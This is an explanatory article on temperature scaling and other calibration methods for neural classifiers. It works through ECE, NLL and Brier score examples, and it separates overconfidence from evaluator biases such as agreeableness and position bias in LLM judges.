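# Temperature scaling, its adaptive extensions, and the difference between overconfidence and evaluator bias

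## What calibration, overconfidence and evaluator bias are

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting the probabilities that a trained classifier attaches to its answers. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or chatbot replies into acceptable and unacceptable. Most modern classifiers give probabilities that are often systematically off, for instance 95% on answers that are right only 80% of the time. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one number, fitted to labelled examples, so that the probabilities come closer to how often the answers are right. Adaptive versions let that number vary with the input, the task or the word.

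Statisticians have studied whether stated probabilities match outcomes for about 75 years, by a count repeated in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025). For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster states a 70% chance of rain. Newer work concerns large language models that developers use to grade the work of other models. Such a grader can be overconfident, like any classifier, and its verdicts can also lean in one direction, such as towards approval. These faults are easy to confuse because both lead people to trust the verdicts too much, but they are separate quantities and either can occur without the other.

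### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have logits (4, 2, 1), their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% (they total 99% because of rounding). The model answers with the first class, and its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer, is 84%.

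Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to all three multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. With two classes, a single difference therefore determines both probabilities. That difference is the logarithm of the odds, which is why "logit" also means log-odds. A difference of 2 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%, and a difference of about 4.6 gives 99%.

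The spread of the logits strongly affects the model's confidence. Doubling them from (4, 2, 1) to (8, 4, 2) raises the probability of the first class from 84% to 98%, but the model still chooses that class.

### What it means for a model to be calibrated

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work on neural networks uses. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

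$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. These percentages are defined over a population of inputs, so calibration is a property of the model and that population together. Confidence is continuous, so almost no two answers have exactly the same value, and nobody can check the condition exactly on a finite sample. Practical checks therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins.

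A reliability diagram plots such a check, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a bar or point for each bin. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that accuracy is lower than confidence. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that points drawn at the centre of each bin can be off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Drawing each point at the bin's average confidence fixes this. The survey also notes that with $K$ classes confidence never drops below $1/K$, so the diagram for a choice between two options starts at 50%. A plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few answers.

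Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence there. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives 100 answers, and three equal bins divide the range from 0 to 1:

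| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.12, or 12%. Average confidence over all 100 answers is 75% and accuracy is 63%, so this model is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence exceeds its average accuracy. The difference is also 12 points, but only because accuracy doesn't exceed confidence in any group of answers. ECE measures the size of each gap and ignores its direction. If 21 of the 30 middle answers had been right instead of 15, the middle gap would still be 0.10 and the ECE would still be 0.12, but average confidence would exceed accuracy by just 6 points.

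ECE also depends on the bins. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads using five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.18. Nine predictions is a very small sample, but with real models most predictions fall in the top few bins, so the other bins contribute almost nothing to the ECE. Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. A model that reports 80% confidence on every text, and is right 95% of the time on short texts and 65% on long ones, will look perfectly calibrated if the two kinds are equally common. Lane describes a modified diagram that splits each bin into groups of inputs to expose these errors.

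Then there is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which needs no bins:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class of example $i$. A true class given 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, one given 50% adds 0.69, and one given 1% adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. Only the true probabilities minimise the expected NLL. But NLL reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a low value alone doesn't show that the confidences are right. In deep learning, NLL is called cross-entropy loss, and classifiers are usually trained to minimise it.

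### Why an accurate model can be badly calibrated

Training can widen the gap between the largest logit and the others long after the model's answers have stopped changing. This can change the model's calibration, which depends on the size of that gap, without affecting its accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest.

Guo and colleagues traced how networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in them, and a large network has the capacity to do so. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, an image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, using a variant of the design that skips layers at random during training. Late in training, its classification error on unseen test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on them got worse. *On Calibration of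 Modern Neural Networks* reports an ECE of 12.7% for this ResNet and 4.9% for LeNet-5, a much older and less accurate design. Greater depth, greater width and a weaker penalty on large weights were all associated with worse calibration in the experiments, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes.

More accurate models can be underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in newer image models tested on ImageNet, a standard image collection with a thousand classes. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. The more accurate model was again the worse calibrated of the two, but this time it was underconfident, so one has to measure the direction of the error for each model.

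### LLM judges and the two ways they can err

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, accepts or compares outputs, usually those of other models. Developers turned to LLM judges because open-ended tasks have no answer key, so no simple program can check, for example, whether a travel blog post is engaging, and human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges. They found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

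In one common format, the judge accepts or rejects a single output, or gives it a grade that a cut-off can turn into a yes or no. In the other, it picks the better of two outputs. Either way the judge is a two-class classifier, so everything above applies to it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, obtained a judge's confidence in a choice between A and B by applying softmax to the logits of the tokens "A" and "B" and keeping the larger probability. They also tried asking the judge to state its confidence, and asking the same question ten times and counting votes.

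They ran 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. With self-reported confidence, GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs and had an ECE of 39%. The best of the 14, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4% with an ECE of 12%. The results at the bottom of the ranking call for some caution, because Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring probably counted something besides wrong picks as errors, which would also inflate the ECE.

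None of these figures shows which mistakes a judge makes. For that, one sets the judge's verdicts against human labels in a two-by-two table. Here is an invented judge that has graded 1,000 outputs, of which human experts consider 900 valid:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Invalid output | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, here 864 out of 900, or 96%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects, here 25 out of 100, or 25%. In medical statistics, these rates are called sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write them as conditional probabilities in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use $Z = 1$ for a response that humans judge correct and $\hat{Z} = 1$ for one that the judge marks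 correct, so TPR is $\Pr(\hat{Z}=1 \mid Z=1)$ and TNR is $\Pr(\hat{Z}=0 \mid Z=0)$.

The judge in the table is right on 889 of 1,000 outputs, fewer than the 900 it would get right by accepting everything. When invalid outputs are rare, overall accuracy barely measures how well a judge catches them.

The invented rates are close to real ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. High overall accuracy masked the low TNR because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro did catch 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it had the lowest TPR of the group, 83.8%. The study covers only one task, and the rates could well differ on others.

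Agreeableness is one form of evaluator bias, which is any systematic error in verdicts or scores in one direction. Other forms appear when a judge chooses between two outputs. Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its preference in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, while an early Claude model favoured the first in 75%. This is a hard test, because people could not always tell the answers apart. The two-by-two table also covers position bias if its rows are "the first answer is really better" and "the second answer is really better". A judge that favours the first answer will score well in the first row and badly in the second. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. *Judging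 the Judges* (2026) reports that its strength varies between model families, so a measurement on one judge may not hold for another. Judges may also prefer their own outputs, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists as self-enhancement bias, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether theirs did.

### Overconfident, biased, or both

A judge that reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time is overconfident by nine percentage points. If it wrongly rejects 10% of valid outputs and wrongly accepts 10% of invalid ones, its TPR and TNR are both 90%, so it is overconfident but not biased toward accepting or rejecting outputs.

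The judge in the table above accepts three quarters of the bad outputs, so it is biased. We can establish this without looking at its confidence scores.

A judge can be biased without being overconfident. Lee and colleagues consider the extreme case of a judge with a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, which accepts every output and so reports a pass rate of 100% whatever the true rate is. If 90% of the outputs are valid and this judge gives every acceptance a confidence of 90%, its confidence matches its accuracy and its ECE is zero. Pavlovic gives a similar example with pictures. If seven in ten show cats, a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell cats from dogs.

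An LLM judge can be both biased and overconfident. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four open models whether text passages were relevant to search queries and compared the verdicts with human labels. In the yes-or-no version, on queries from 2020, Gemma was heavily biased towards "relevant". It wrongly rated 44.8% of passages as relevant and 1.7% as irrelevant, so it was right on only about 54%. Yet all four models averaged over 95% confidence in this version, on wrong verdicts as well as right ones. The models have only three to eight billion parameters, so these rates may not carry over to larger judges.

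The same models also compared pairs of passages in both orders. Swapping the order often changed which passage the model chose. In about three quarters of those cases, the model's confidence was above 95% both times, although at most one of the two choices could be right.

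## Fitting a single temperature and checking the result

Overconfidence is the easier of the two faults to correct, because developers can often reduce it without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between the logits and lowers the confidence. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence, and $T = 1$ changes nothing. At very high temperatures, all $K$ classes have probabilities near $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1.

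The logits (4, 2, 1) gave probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. With $T = 2$ they become (2, 1, 0.5), whose exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The model still predicts the first class, because dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which one is largest. Accuracy therefore stays the same.

Chatbot users may know "temperature" as a setting, chosen by hand, that makes generated text more or less random. Temperature scaling uses the same formula but fits the temperature to labelled data.

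### The procedure

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the model on them and record the logits and the true class of each.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the calibration set.
4. From then on, divide the model's logits by that $T$ before the softmax.
5. Compare calibration before and after on a further set of labelled examples, which played no part in training or fitting.

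Training examples are unsuitable for fitting the temperature because a large network gets nearly all of them right, which makes its high confidence look justified. Guo and colleagues point out that the temperature can be fitted on the validation set that developers already keep for choosing settings such as the learning rate. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, fitted the temperature on 5,000 and tested on 10,000.

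Fitting a single temperature takes relatively few labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial images, used 400 labels to fit each temperature.

Some models return only probabilities, not logits. Temperature scaling still works if the probability of every class is available, because the logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for all classes, and the softmax cancels the constant. One can also skip the logarithms, raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and divide by the total. For $T = 2$, the square roots of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 are 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205, and dividing them by their sum gives 63%, 23% and 14% again.

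The third step is quick. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. The Python library scikit-learn now includes temperature scaling as an option.

Fitting a temperature by minimising NLL can correct a model that became overconfident while minimising NLL. The usual explanation is that a network with millions of parameters can fit the quirks of its training set, while a single temperature fitted to fresh data can hardly overfit. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), a paper on the mathematics of temperature scaling, also gives this explanation, but adds that theoretical work on very large models suggests a more complicated picture.

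### A worked fit

Suppose a two-class classifier gives every answer a confidence of 95% and is right 80% of the time. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the two logits differ by $\ln 19$, about 2.94. To report 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, they should differ by $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The temperature that turns one into the other is

$$T = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln 4} \approx 2.12$$

Minimising NLL gives the same number. The third column below shows the average NLL per answer at several temperatures. The last column shows what the average NLL would be if the model's own probabilities were true.

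| $T$ | Confidence | Observed NLL | NLL implied by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 2.12 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In practice we have to estimate the classifier's 80% accuracy from labeled examples. With 100 calibration examples, the estimate has a standard error of four percentage points. An estimate one standard error too low (76%) would give a temperature of 2.55, and one too high (84%) would give 1.78, so a fit on 100 labels is fairly rough. With 400 labels, the same calculation gives a range from 1.94 to 2.33.

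### Why there is one best temperature

Mattei and Loureiro work with $\beta = 1/T$, the inverse temperature, which makes the algebra simpler. For one example with true class $y$, the NLL is

$$\ell(\beta) = -\beta z_y + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_k}$$

The first term is linear in $\beta$. The second derivative of the other term is the variance of the logit of a class drawn from the tempered probabilities. A variance is never negative, so each example's loss is convex in $\beta$, and so is their sum, the NLL. A solver that keeps reducing the NLL therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The NLL isn't convex in $T$ (it flattens out at high temperatures), but it still has only one minimum.

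At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero, which gives a matching condition:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if labels followed the tempered probabilities $p_{ik}$. Equivalently, the observed NLL equals the NLL implied by the model's probabilities, as in the middle row of the table. At lower temperatures the observed NLL is higher than the implied NLL, a sign of overconfidence, and at higher temperatures it is lower.

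This condition concerns an average over the whole calibration set, so it doesn't guarantee calibration at each level of confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier gives half its answers 99% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives the other half 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Only the first half needs correcting. The best single temperature is about 2.04, which lowers 99% to 90% but also lowers 60% to 55%. The first half is now almost exactly calibrated, but the second is underconfident. Even the average confidence, 73%, doesn't match the overall accuracy of 75%.

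Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative rule, expectation consistency, which picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. Here that would be about 1.67, giving confidences of 94% and 56% for the two groups. Both groups are still off by four points, and no single temperature can calibrate both.

The NLL has no minimum at a positive, finite temperature in two cases. The first is a calibration set on which the model makes no errors, covered below. The second is a classifier that is worse than guessing. If the two-class classifier above were right only 40% of the time, the ideal logit difference would be negative. No positive temperature can produce that, so the fit would raise $T$ without limit and push every confidence towards 50%. Mattei and Loureiro's proposition gives a unique minimum whenever the calibration set contains at least one error, which overlooks this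 second case. A competent image classifier is unlikely to be worse than guessing, but a judge of subtle errors might be, and a huge fitted temperature would be a sign of it.

### What a temperature does to the probabilities

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes. For the logits (4, 2, 1), it is 0.52 at $T = 1$ and 0.91 at $T = 2$, and the maximum for three classes is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a classifier's probabilities for a given input. Mattei and Loureiro prove this by showing that the derivative of the entropy with respect to $\beta$ is $-\beta$ times the variance of the logits, the same variance as before. They also show that the result holds for most other reasonable measures of spread.

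Many distributions over three classes have an entropy of 0.91. The tempered one is a good choice because it is the closest of these to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. A temperature therefore adds the required uncertainty while changing the model's probabilities as little as possible. Guo and colleagues had derived the formula from a related principle, showing that the tempered probabilities have the highest entropy of all those that satisfy the matching condition.

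These results hold for one input at a time, and averages over many inputs can behave differently. Suppose a classifier gives class A a probability of 99% on half the inputs and 20% on the other half, for an average of 59.5%. With $T = 2$ these become 91% and 33%. Although each prediction moves towards 50%, the average moves away from it, to 62%. Mattei and Loureiro warn of such effects on class proportions, which matter to anyone who adds up probabilities to estimate how many inputs belong to a class.

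Generated text is another exception to the rule that a higher temperature raises entropy. A language model applies its temperature to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which a higher temperature lowers the entropy of the whole text.

### Platt, vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest of a family of corrections that apply a linear function to the logits and then the softmax. Developers fit them all by minimising NLL on a calibration set, though the larger ones usually also need a penalty against overfitting.

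| Method | New logits | Fitted numbers | With 100 classes | Can it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $z_k / T$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Platt (two classes) | $az + b$ | 2 | – | Yes |
| Vector | $w_k z_k + b_k$ | $2K$ | 200 | Yes |
| Matrix | $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$ | $K^2 + K$ | 10,100 | Yes |
| Dirichlet | $\mathbf{W}\log\boldsymbol{\pi} + \mathbf{b}$ | $K^2 + K$ | 10,100 | Yes |

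Platt scaling replaces the log-odds $z$ of a two-class model with $az + b$. With $b = 0$ and a positive $a$, it is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and intercept $b_k$. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect the score of another, so a high score for "wolf" can lower the probability of "dog". *Classifier Calibration* compares matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer to the network, with the same risk of overfitting. Dirichlet scaling has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from the log-probabilities $\log\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

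Unlike a temperature, the intercept can change which class is predicted. Suppose a filter calculates the log-odds $z$ that a comment is acceptable, and Platt scaling gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$. A comment with $z = 1$ originally had a 73% probability of being acceptable. Its new log-odds are $0.5 \times 1 - 1 = -0.5$, or 38%, so the filter now rejects it. The filter also now rejects every other comment with $z$ between 0 and 2, which covers original probabilities from 50% to 88%. This may well improve accuracy if the filter was too lenient, but it may reduce accuracy if the intercept was fitted to too few examples. With more than two classes, only differences between the intercepts affect the probabilities, because the softmax cancels any constant added to all of them.

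Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the answer. Suppose $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$ always has its largest entry in the same place as $\mathbf{z}$, and in the same places if there are ties. If all the logits are zero, every class ties, so the intercepts must all be equal. They then apply the rule to other logits with ties. If three classes tie at 1 and the rest are at 0, the three must still tie after the correction, and the same goes for two of them alone. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the off-diagonal entries within each column of $\mathbf{W}$ are equal. The case where all classes tie at 1 then fixes the diagonal, which leaves

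$$\mathbf{W} = \beta \mathbf{I} + \mathbf{1}\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{T}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \gamma \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the superscript turns the column $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ into a row. The parts with $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $\gamma$ add the same amount to every logit, so the softmax cancels them. Only $\beta$ remains, and it must be positive to keep the largest logit largest.

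The theorem covers all possible logits, so matrix scaling might still leave every answer unchanged on a particular dataset. But guaranteeing that answers won't change while allowing more flexibility than a single temperature requires a nonlinear correction, such as a temperature that depends on the input.

### Where the method came from

The earliest use that Mattei and Loureiro found is from 1958, when the statistician David Cox tested whether stated probabilities for yes-or-no events were right. He multiplied their log-odds by a fitted number, the $\beta$ of this section. A value of 1 was consistent with calibration. A value between 0 and 1 meant the probabilities varied too much, which researchers would now call overconfidence, and a value above 1 meant they varied too little. Medical researchers still use versions of this test to check models that predict patients' risks.

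John Platt published his two-parameter version in 1999 to get probabilities from support vector machines, whose raw scores are not probabilities. He fitted the correction on the same data as the classifier, so he replaced the labels 1 and 0 with values slightly inside that range to guard against overfitting.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the tempered softmax popular in 2015 as a way to train small networks to imitate large ones. Guo and colleagues proposed it for calibration in 2017 and wrote that they knew of no earlier use for that purpose.

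### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. They fitted temperature, vector and matrix scaling to each, together with three methods that sort predictions into bins and give each bin its own probability. They measured ECE with 15 bins. Some of their results:

| Dataset and network | ECE before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Error before | Error after matrix |
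|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 27.83% | 38.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 6.21% | 6.42% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no result | 22.31% | no result |
| 20 News, text network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 20.06% | 22.00% |
| Reuters, text network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 2.97% | 3.52% |

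On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had 10,100 parameters to fit with only 5,000 images. It made calibration worse than no correction and turned many right answers into wrong ones. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, the fit did not converge. Vector scaling did almost as well as temperature scaling, but mostly because it learned nearly identical multipliers for the different classes and so applied almost the same correction. Guo and colleagues concluded from this that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional.

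Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image cases and in none of the four text cases, although there it was always within one percentage point of the best. "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that temperature scaling beat all other methods on the image tasks. The binning methods can also increase classification error. On ImageNet, histogram binning, the simplest of them, reduced the ResNet's ECE to 4.36% but raised its error from 22% to 48%.

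Temperature scaling improved ECE on every dataset except Reuters, a set of news articles in eight categories, where ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%. The network was already well calibrated and made few errors, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the data split or the choice of bins may have affected the measurement. The increase is probably noise, because the network's NLL fell from 0.102 to 0.099.

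They also suspected that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, worsens calibration. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse. Strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. The best temperature rose steadily during training, as we would expect if the network kept inflating its logits after it had learned to classify.

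Later work has confirmed the basic result and narrowed its scope. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.46% to 1.17%, close to the 2017 figures. But some newer training methods already restrain confidence, which leaves little for a temperature to correct. With one of them, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.60% before temperature scaling and 0.70% after. Calibration also depends on architecture. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image models of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets rely on.

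Recent work is also more favourable to matrix scaling. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue that its problem is overfitting, which the right kind of penalty can control. With such a penalty, and more careful preprocessing and optimisation, they report substantial gains over existing linear methods, including temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues had thought that no penalty would be enough for a correction with tens of thousands of parameters and a small calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro still recommend a temperature for very accurate classifiers, where changing the predicted class is more likely to hurt than help. That seems a sensible default when labels are scarce. With thousands of labels and a modest number of classes, both methods are worth trying and comparing on fresh data.

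### Checking the result

ECE is the usual score for the final step, but it is unreliable on small test sets. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at 80% confidence, 20 will be right on average, but it could easily be 18 or 22 by chance. ECE counts a gap in either direction as error, and the typical gap here is about six percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore have an ECE above zero, and using more bins raises it further because each bin holds fewer answers. The before-and-after comparison should at least use the same test examples and the same binning rule.

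For these reasons *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrated LLM judges, relies mainly on NLL and the Brier score, and uses ECE only as a secondary check, with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, where the true class counts as 1 and the others as 0:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right)^2$$

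For the classifier that reports 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time, a right answer has a Brier score of $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$ and a wrong one $0.95^2 + 0.95^2 = 1.805$, so the average is 0.365. With $T = 2.12$, the average falls to 0.32. The remaining 0.32 comes from how often the classifier is wrong and from its giving right and wrong answers the same confidence, which a temperature can't change. Pavlovic's model that always answers "cat" does poorly on both NLL and the Brier score for the same reason, despite its ECE of zero.

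Subtracting average accuracy from average confidence shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. Maximum calibration error, the largest gap between the two in any bin, is relevant where a single badly calibrated range could do damage, but it is even more sensitive to the choice of bins than ECE. On a set of film reviews in five grades, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE from 6.7% to 2.6% but raised the maximum error from 28% to 45%. A bin with only a few answers can produce a gap that large.

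### Calibration sets without errors

If the model gets every calibration example right, more confidence always lowers the NLL, so the best $\beta$ is infinite and the best $T$ is zero. A solver will return a tiny temperature, or its lower limit if it has one, and the corrected model will assign nearly 100% confidence to every prediction.

A model can easily make no errors on a small calibration set by chance. A classifier with a 3% error rate has about a 22% chance of making no errors on 50 examples, and the fit would then make a possibly overconfident model extremely overconfident. The task may instead be truly deterministic and the model may have mastered it, in which case near-certainty is correct, but Mattei and Loureiro consider a small calibration set the more realistic explanation.

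One of their two remedies is to require $T \ge 1$, so that the correction never raises confidence. This is safe for overconfident models, but it can't correct underconfident ones, such as the ConvNeXt model that Hekler and colleagues tested.

The other remedy is Laplace smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. If the classifier that always reports 95% gets 50 out of 50 right, the smoothed accuracy is 51 out of 52, or 98%, and the temperature is $\ln 19 / \ln 51$, about 0.75. Confidence then rises from 95% to 98% instead of 100%. The two imaginary answers matter less as the amount of data grows. Platt's softened labels use the same idea.

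### When the data change

A fitted temperature is correct only for data similar to the calibration set. Suppose the classifier with $T = 2.12$ starts to receive harder inputs but produces the same logits as before. It still reports 80% confidence but is now right only 60% of the time, so the correct temperature would be $\ln 19 / \ln 1.5$, about 7.3. The outputs alone don't reveal the error, because the confidences have not changed.

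Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, were the first to test this on a large scale. They fitted temperatures on clean validation data and then damaged the test data. For two sets of images they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. For Criteo, a set of 37 million records about clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones. They also tested ensembles, which here average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The median ECE over the damaged versions of each dataset was:

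| Dataset | No correction | Temperature | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

A temperature fitted to clean images still improved calibration on damaged ones, at least in the median case. Heavier damage led to much larger calibration errors. With a temperature, the ECE was 0.18 or more for a quarter of the damaged versions of CIFAR-10. On Criteo, the uncorrected model had a lower ECE than the model with a temperature, and the ensemble did not improve on the uncorrected model either. An ensemble also takes about ten times as much computation to train and run.

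In a harsher test in 2026, Lehmann and colleagues took 16 existing image models, left them unchanged, and trained a simple linear classifier on top of each for four sets of satellite and aerial images. They fitted a temperature on 400 clean images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the eight models trained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE was 0.400 without a temperature and 0.403 with one. For the general-purpose models, it rose from 0.241 to 0.251.

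The temperature had almost no effect, probably because there was so little miscalibration to fit. The average ECE on clean images was already below 0.04, so the fitted temperatures can't have been far from 1. The alternatives weren't much better. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at that level of cloud, and a probabilistic classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The image corruption was synthetic and often extreme, and nobody retrained the underlying models, so these figures show how badly a temperature can fail, which may not be typical. With motion blur at the same level, 13 of the 16 uncorrected models still had an ECE below 0.2.

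Low confidence was not a useful warning sign either. Discarding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence normally raises accuracy on the rest, but under heavy damage the gain fell to about zero. Labeling a sample of the new data is the dependable way to check whether an old temperature still works, and the same sample can be used to fit a new one.

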